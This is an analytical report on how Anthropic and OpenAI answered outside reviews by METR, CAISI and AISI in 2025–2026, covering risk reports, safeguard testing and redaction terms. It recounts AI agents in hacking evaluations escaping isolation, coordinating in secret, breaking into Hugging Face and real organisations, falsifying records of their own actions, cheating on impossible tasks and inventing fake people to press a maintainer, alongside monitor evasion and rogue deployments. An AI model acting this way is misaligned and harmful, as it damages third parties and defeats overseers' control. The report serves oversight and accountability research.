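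Of the 16 employees, three at first said that a replacement was likely, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was therefore that, after follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR classed the miscount as a significant issue in how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

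METR also criticised how Anthropic had conducted the survey. Anthropic told employees in the title and opening lines that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table containing the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged employees to give reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have corrected anyone who misunderstood the question and understated the risk. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

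Sixteen people is also a small sample. If one researcher in ten thought the model was ready, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. A larger survey would only partly help, because employees can be wrong in the same direction. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge that effect accurately, particularly for a model they have used only briefly.

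METR's broader objection was that even a perfect survey would have answered too narrow a question. AI systems might run every experiment, write all the code and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This would not be full automation, but METR thought it could still speed up AI progress enormously and create the same danger. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous sciences. METR considered this likely but wanted to see an argument for it.

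METR again produced two versions. The updated one omits two issues, the miscount and a minor complaint that the risk report had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. METR removed them because it expected Anthropic to make both edits, but the company had not yet published either, so the removals don't show that it had adopted the corrections. The edits would also change only a few words, and METR's finding that the evidence was inadequate to support the conclusion appears in both versions.

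METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had taken over a dangerous field of science. Private information from Anthropic also helped, though it was not enough by itself. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information and might have classed some issues as critical.

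METR's grades can therefore make a badly supported argument look better than it is. They measure how far a flaw threatens the conclusion, and outside evidence can support a conclusion that the developer has not justified. Some of that evidence, such as months of uneventful public use, came too late to inform the decision to release.

The review was also slow relative to the technology. METR received the supporting material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published its review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The risk report applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither the report nor METR's agreement with it covered the new model.

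### The August 2026 report

Three months later, Anthropic had changed its approach to automated research, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety framework now sets the threshold at the point where its models' overall abilities are improving, or will soon improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from, say, more computing power. A company could cross this threshold while people still directed the work, a possibility that METR had said the February argument missed. METR had also recommended leading indicators of progress, and the private August report contained at least one, from which METR later calculated the 1.97-fold speed-up.

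Both changes match the advice in the May review, but this is weak evidence that the review caused them. Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of model improvement in February, before METR began the review. Anthropic also wrote, when it first published the survey, that it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. As its models improved, it would have needed a better test than the entry-level researcher test even if METR had not complained.

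METR's narrower advice was to include an answer option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%), survey more employees, and word the questions neutrally. The new threshold does not show whether Anthropic's later surveys follow any of this advice, because a company can change the question its risk assessment depends on and still ask it in a leading way to a small group of employees.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

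METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains a more serious disagreement. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that its private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two overall. METR suggested the wording "roughly two", which was close to what Anthropic had written privately.

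By early November, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a filing for its planned share offering that Cotra quotes. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The filing is more candid than the August report, and METR's criticism may have contributed to the change. But Anthropic's models had improved in the meantime, and American companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. Either could explain the new wording on its own.

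Some of the worst news in Anthropic's August report concerned bioweapons, which METR's reviews did not cover. Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological weapons sections of the February report, and its two reviews of the August report dealt with misalignment and automated research. Constantin also writes that Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict. METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion on sabotage and automated research that spring, so Anthropic became less reassuring about these risks without an outside reviewer first rejecting its conclusions.

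### Which advice Anthropic took up

Anthropic responded most readily when METR asked it to correct a fact, explain an argument or disclose existing evidence, and was slower to produce new evidence. The difference is easier to see in the eight recommendations at the end of the October 2025 review, because METR revisited several of the same subjects in March and Anthropic did so in August.

| METR's advice in October 2025 | What followed |
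|---|---|
| Document worrying incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers | In March METR asked for a broad analysis of how often warning signs occur inside the company |
| Find upper limits on what models can do in tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours | In March METR found very limited evidence of such limits and asked for better tests |
| Check monitoring systems against known or deliberately created misbehaviour | METR attacked some of the monitors itself in March; Anthropic included evaluations of its monitoring in August |
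| Test whether models can tell an evaluation from real use | METR repeated the advice in March; Anthropic listed the problem as a limitation in August |
| Run experiments on whether models can evade monitors through subtle reasoning | In March METR found the evidence limited and asked for experiments that train models to hide their reasoning |
| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on the model's written reasoning | Anthropic had suggested steps for future models by the time METR published the advice |
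| Explore removing discussions of scheming from training data | METR did not repeat the advice in March |
| Make more predictions about model performance in advance | In March METR still found few testable predictions about long tasks |

Four of the eight, on upper limits, monitoring, evaluation awareness and hidden reasoning, reappeared in some form five months later. By contrast, Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report within six days of receiving METR's draft comments, which led METR to drop eight minor or significant objections. Part of the gap arises because experiments take longer than editing. But METR thought in March that useful tests of the models' upper limits were still feasible, and Anthropic was relying on 16 employees' opinions instead. This roughly fits the decision rule that a developer accepts advice more readily when it is less burdensome.

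Monitoring is the best example of a change that went beyond documents. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 26 March, two weeks after its review of the Opus 4.6 report had recommended this kind of test. But a three-week exercise that finished by 26 March must have started by 5 March, a week before the review came out, so the published review cannot have prompted it. The draft review that Anthropic received on 25 February or the advice from October could have prompted the exercise, or the two organisations might have planned it independently of both.

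In March METR also recommended that Anthropic automatically monitor closer to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which would be a continuing cost. Anthropic was then monitoring about 10%. In August it described its monitoring in detail, including blocking measures and monitoring during training. This detail helps a reviewer judge the system, but catching misbehaviour in unchecked sessions would require wider coverage.

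A developer can accept a criticism without fully acting on it, as Anthropic did with evaluation awareness. In its August list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed, and that its models might be better at acting covertly. Readers can therefore treat the conclusion with more caution, but the acknowledgment does not answer METR's question about how far the problem affects the results. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

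These comparisons require some guesswork because Anthropic has not published a reply to each recommendation. METR's work with OpenAI suggests a better format. In 2025, METR advised OpenAI on how to test gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, for severe risks. That October, METR published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. This format lets readers check which recommendations the developer adopted and judge any reasons it gives for refusing others. A similar summary of Anthropic's responses would have made it easy to see why its 2026 report left out the assumption about other developers.

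None of METR's three reviews up to May 2026 recommended that Anthropic delay, restrict or withdraw a model. METR had little reason to, since it agreed with the company's main conclusion each time. Anthropic's release decisions did not change, but this is not evidence that the company would either ignore or follow such advice. Most of the changes it did make could not have prevented a launch.

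## How companies responded to reported flaws and incident investigations

A developer can dispute a criticism of its reasoning more easily than an outsider's demonstration of a working attack on one of its products. In July 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed both within one business day.

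### Flaws that government testers reported

OpenAI very probably made that repair because of CAISI's report. CAISI had first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, and changed its mind only after it built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's own staff could easily have reached the same first conclusion and stopped investigating.

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI to test the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. When AISI's attacks succeeded, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI wrote that some reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous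 content. It did not say how many faults it fixed or how long the repairs took.

AISI could check the repairs by attacking the strengthened safeguards. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, AISI could still find attacks that worked against the whole system, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker who did the same.

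Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day in September 2025. The company says it gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, before and after deploying them, and patched some of the weaknesses they found. One attack led it to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of weaknesses, a much larger job than blocking a single attack. It was still using another recent attack to improve its defences when it published the account. Anthropic did not state how many reports it received or how long repairs took.

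Most of the public information about this work comes from the two companies, which had an incentive to describe it as a success. The governments offered some confirmation. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cited "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations", which supports the claim that the testing led to the repairs. But both NIST and AISI referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, so outsiders can't tell what share of the reported faults the companies fixed, or whether they left the expensive ones unfixed.

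### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident investigation starts after harm has occurred, so the developer already has reasons to change before the reviewer arrives. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with its usual safeguards reduced. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face. Some later gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

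OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected system, and the company resumed testing. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the outage had not understood that the agents were communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

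METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that this would include tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs and assessing whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The actual inquiry was much narrower. On 29 July, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agreed on seven questions. These concerned the models involved, their instructions, what the models did and why, and whether they had hidden their actions or worked together. The last question, which OpenAI proposed, was whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards,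 its internal investigation or its planned remedies.

Within those limits, the inquiry produced facts that OpenAI had an interest in playing down. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents falsified some of the records of their own actions, though only in small tests. Their written reasoning showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

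OpenAI responded to complaints about the evidence it had supplied. It had planned for Wijk and colleagues to work at its offices for two days, and it first gave them about 285 transcripts. After early drafts of their report described gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and increased the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They substantially revised the report after each visit. They estimate that the final set covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

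### Why OpenAI changed its practices

OpenAI's changes after the incident were far more expensive than fixing a product flaw. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tested and strengthened its security, and it moved staff to safety work. When it published its account on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

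OpenAI also changed how it supervises its models. It now requires automated monitoring of their written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. It is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have led OpenAI to stop the evaluation in June if the system had classed the alert as severe.

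The incident is the most likely cause of these changes. OpenAI attributes them to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Before the outside inquiry was published, OpenAI had announced the training pause, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* had covered some of its new defences. The investigators may have influenced OpenAI in private, since its own report drew partly on their work. But they had agreed not to address its remedies, so they were poorly placed to ask for a pause or a new rule on alerts.

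Publicity probably affected what OpenAI disclosed more than what it repaired. After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI could hardly have hidden its role for long. But it would have had strong reasons to secure its research computers even if nobody outside had found out, because the agents had taken over some of them. Legal risk may also have contributed, since the agents had broken into another company's systems.

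Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the new measures work. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the incident, which is different from testing the remedies. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but an incident the company has already studied is easier to catch than a new one.

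### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The models had been working in test environments supplied by Irregular, an outside company that helps developers run such evaluations. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

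Anthropic stated that it began this search in response to OpenAI's incident. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusions, which dated back as far as April. Without the search, the intrusions might have stayed hidden. Anthropic told Irregular about them on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website from an Irregular test. OpenAI's public disclosure therefore helped uncover faults in work for two developers, although no reviewer had recommended a search.

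That same week, on 28 July, the government tester AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm.

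AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, without monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, and it promised to change both practices. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. OpenAI (2026) responded quickly, but promised only to review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks, including internet access, monitoring and when to stop a test.

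### Anthropic's pauses and new rules

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company had also paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed by that date, but some high-risk training environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already announced a similar pause.

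During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to practices such as sealing off the internet by default and monitoring the model continuously. In this case the developer was making recommendations to its reviewers, and it had more leverage than reviewers usually have because it controls access to the models.

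A developer that pauses outside testing is also not necessarily giving something up. The pause removes a source of danger, but outsiders will know less about an unreleased model unless the developer delays its release by the same amount of time.

Some of the remedies were very similar because the organisations had had similar accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all concluded that impossible tasks encourage models to look for forbidden solutions. AISI said on 4 August that it would check whether tasks were solvable, and Anthropic asked its testers to do the same on 31 August. Wijk and colleagues published their findings about impossible tasks between those dates, too late to have given AISI the idea, and Anthropic had its own transcripts to learn from.

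### The review Anthropic requested

METR's review of the Anthropic incidents had its clearest effect before METR reported anything. Anthropic said that while collecting transcripts to share with METR in August, it noticed that its first search had missed a set of tests with internet access. Those tests contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. It might eventually have found the missing tests without the review.

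In September Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that the systems they attacked were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. For example, Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers gave it stronger hints that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

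METR's inquiry is a less likely cause of this correction, because Anthropic based the correction on its own experiments and attributed the original mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Still, a company that expects METR to read the same transcripts has an extra reason to correct an overly favourable account first. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect this effect.

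Anthropic's evidence that it had fixed the problem was mixed. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but its separate monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though a company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left out the last result.

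METR's agreement with Anthropic was broader than the one for the OpenAI inquiry. It initially ran for eight weeks, covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. This gave METR a better chance of finding causes that Anthropic had overlooked. But the pauses, the new classifier and the rules for outside testers came before METR reported, so its findings cannot have caused them.

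### Repairs, reorganisation and delayed releases

The request to repair ChatGPT Agent was about as easy to grant as any a reviewer can make. OpenAI already wanted the product to be secure, CAISI had shown that the attack worked, and the fix took a day. Reviewers who ask a developer to delay a release are asking it to give up far more, and they often have only an argument that something might go wrong.

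Anthropic has accepted disruption to its training work when its own staff saw the need. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. It did this partly because it had discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the models' written reasoning. METR had warned against such training in October 2025, so the new protections against it count as adopting METR's advice. But Anthropic wrote that it had found the problem itself, and another reason for the stop was that its environments were multiplying faster than its staff could check them.

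Reorganising oversight may be easier for a company than a long delay, but it is harder for outsiders to confirm. AISI could test a repaired safeguard by attacking it again. Someone would have to watch OpenAI's staff handle real alerts, probably for months, to find out whether they pause a run within 30 minutes. Embedded evaluators could do this if their agreements allowed it. Until someone does, the public has only OpenAI's description of its new rules.

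None of the cases above shows a voluntary review stopping or delaying a release by itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August while AISI's work on their safeguards continued. OpenAI described that work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. The long pauses in 2026 affected training and evaluations and followed actual break-ins. The pauses may have delayed later releases, but the break-ins would then be the main cause.

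This is only weak evidence that no such case exists. It comes from the company accounts, government statements and METR reviews discussed so far, not from a dedicated search of other company announcements, the safety documents published with each model, or the press. Even a thorough search could miss a case, because a developer that postpones an unannounced launch on a reviewer's private advice does not have to tell anyone.

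## How access, redaction and funding terms shape what reviewers say

A recommendation can work only if the reviewer has seen the problem and is free to describe it. In autumn 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Developers and reviewers negotiate such terms in advance, and the terms affect which problems the public learns about.

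### What reviewers get to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by poisoning the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot observe by questioning the model. Finally, the model may recognise it is being tested.

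Apollo adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, but the dates support it. OpenAI's agents were already using message boards during training in May, two months before the break-in.

Most published test results come from developers. A mapping presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covered 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Of the 519 evaluations it counted, 68% were internal. Internal tests may be sound, but the developer chooses them, runs them and decides whether to publish the results.

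Access to private documents can matter as much as access to models. For its May 2026 review of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, METR received the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the risk report and some results of monitoring for faster research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The public report gave no sign that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", so METR could not have discovered the error without private information.

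A reviewer with this kind of access can also check what the developer has withheld from the public. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. But in May it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its private evidence out of the public report.

One good reason for developers to limit access is that reviewers can be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but an organisation that held secrets from several frontier developers would be an attractive target. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working in the developer's offices on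 its equipment, but they then depend on the company for everything they use, and the company may be able to see what they are investigating.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. METR assessed the companies between 16 February and 16 March. It wrote a private report for each company, asked each which non-public facts METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

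The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. It also describes several features of the procedure that could have made the report too favorable to the companies.

Any company could leave the exercise without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. The report names four companies, but outsiders can't know whether a fifth left. Amazon had previously piloted a risk assessment with METR but does not appear in the report. It may have declined or withdrawn, or METR may never have asked it. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, an industry-wide report will make the industry look safer than it is.

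The exit option may also have affected what METR wrote about the companies that stayed. A company could still leave while negotiating with METR over what to disclose, so METR risked losing a participant if it contested a redaction. METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and that its need for good working relationships influenced both that bar and its decision to offer a silent exit.

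Companies could have non-public facts about themselves removed or published without their name. METR disclosed a redaction only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were therefore removed without notice, which probably made METR's warnings look more speculative than they were.

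Anonymity also reduces the pressure on a company to follow advice. In the earlier decision-rule example, a developer gained 5 from a change that cost 40, and adopted it because refusing carried an 80% chance of a reputational loss of 50. Suppose the reviewer reports the problem at "one of four companies" and the public blames all four equally. The developer's expected reputational loss falls from 40 to 10, so refusing becomes the better choice.

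In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. This is sensible for a single claim, especially if METR treated flattering claims the same way, which it does not say. But weak signs can add up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's monitoring is poor, and a reviewer finds five independent hints, each twice as likely to appear if the monitoring is poor as if it is good. One hint raises the chance to only 18%, but all five raise it to 78%. A careful reviewer who judged each hint separately might well leave out all five.

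METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. That may have been necessary to get four rivals into one report. But it means companies get little credit for unusually good monitoring and avoid embarrassment for poor monitoring.

METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and says the report notes all the redacted information that was important to them. Most of these features favour the companies, so METR's claim that agents could have started small rogue deployments is easier to trust than its claim that the deployments would not have been robust. METR wants future assessments to follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

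### From vetoes to redactions at Anthropic

No company could veto METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies. A veto would have been hard to include because each company could have blocked what METR wrote about the other three. That problem doesn't arise when a review covers one company, and such reviews can still be subject to a veto. In October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report, but did not use it.

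A developer's veto over publication can bias the public record even if it is never used, because reviewers know as they write that a very harsh review might never appear. Readers see only the reviews that developers allowed and cannot tell how many the developers blocked.

On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for a METR team working inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It can therefore keep some material out of a report, although a headline above Boero's (2026) article on the French technology site Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, announced that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic's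 other evaluators, including SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic linked the new access to a pledge it had made in September and to the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge better explains why METR received so much access, because a company could keep the Accord's promise with a far narrower review. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to improve their models more slowly and proposed embedded evaluators as a way to verify any commitments to do so. He named METR as an example and pledged that Anthropic would embed evaluators whatever other companies did.

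The summer's break-ins had greatly strengthened the case for such access, and public alarm about AI was growing. The essay may also have given METR bargaining power, because Anthropic would have been embarrassed if the one evaluator it had named had rejected its terms. METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under that approach, METR may disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material.

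### What the November redactions removed

METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic shows what a reviewer can and can't publish when its findings aren't subject to a veto. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's view that AI caused much of the acceleration.

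Anthropic also let METR publish details that made the company look less than candid, including the figure of 1.97 and the private admission that the speed-up might exceed two. Brinsa reports, however, that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. If Anthropic had simply wanted to remove awkward details, it would probably have removed these first.

It still had broad power to redact. METR describes a right to remove "any non-public information", which could include almost everything that makes inside access valuable. This right seems much broader than the redactions in the October terms for embedded evaluators. An earlier agreement may have governed the assessment, which used data from mid-August onward, or the October terms may be less narrow than they sound.

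According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep other companies from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. This is a serious reason, because METR was studying what makes AI research faster. A detailed account could well have helped rivals speed up, which is the opposite of what Amodei's essay had asked for. But Anthropic would also want to keep this information from rivals for commercial reasons, and readers who can't see it can't judge how much of it would have been dangerous to publish.

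The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared the estimate of a twofold acceleration, so some were presumably less convinced. Outside researchers cannot work out who had the better case. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

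Redactions also weaken recommendations. If METR advises Anthropic to change its threshold and most of the supporting evidence is secret, a journalist or legislator has little to press the company with. Anthropic can correctly reply that outsiders haven't seen all the evidence.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In November 2026 OpenAI divided its first embedded assessments among Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to Mowshowitz, the four have quite different tasks. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the organizations' reports and ask them to delay publication.

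| Evaluator | What it examines | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewards models for subverting control, and whether tests, internal use or written reasoning would reveal it | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
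| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably its monitoring systems | METR's conclusions, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) | A report about released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access terms in unusually full detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff members and will decide on any requests for more access. Transluce says this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access, and expects to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

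The most restrictive condition is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Such models may be more capable than released ones and have fewer safeguards, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but miss deception in an internal one. Its public report could include only the first finding. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has influence over the company, will receive the complete findings, but the public would not know whether the committee had acted on them.

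Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' misunderstandings. It also makes it hard to report problems that employees discuss but have not written down, such as pressure to ignore alerts. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

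Both agreements let the evaluators describe the restrictions placed on them. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can first take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or to the safety committee. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its findings, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rights discourage OpenAI from refusing access, though it remains free to do so. A silent exit like the one in METR's spring exercise would be much harder here, because all four evaluators have been named in advance and Apollo and Transluce have announced what they intend to publish.

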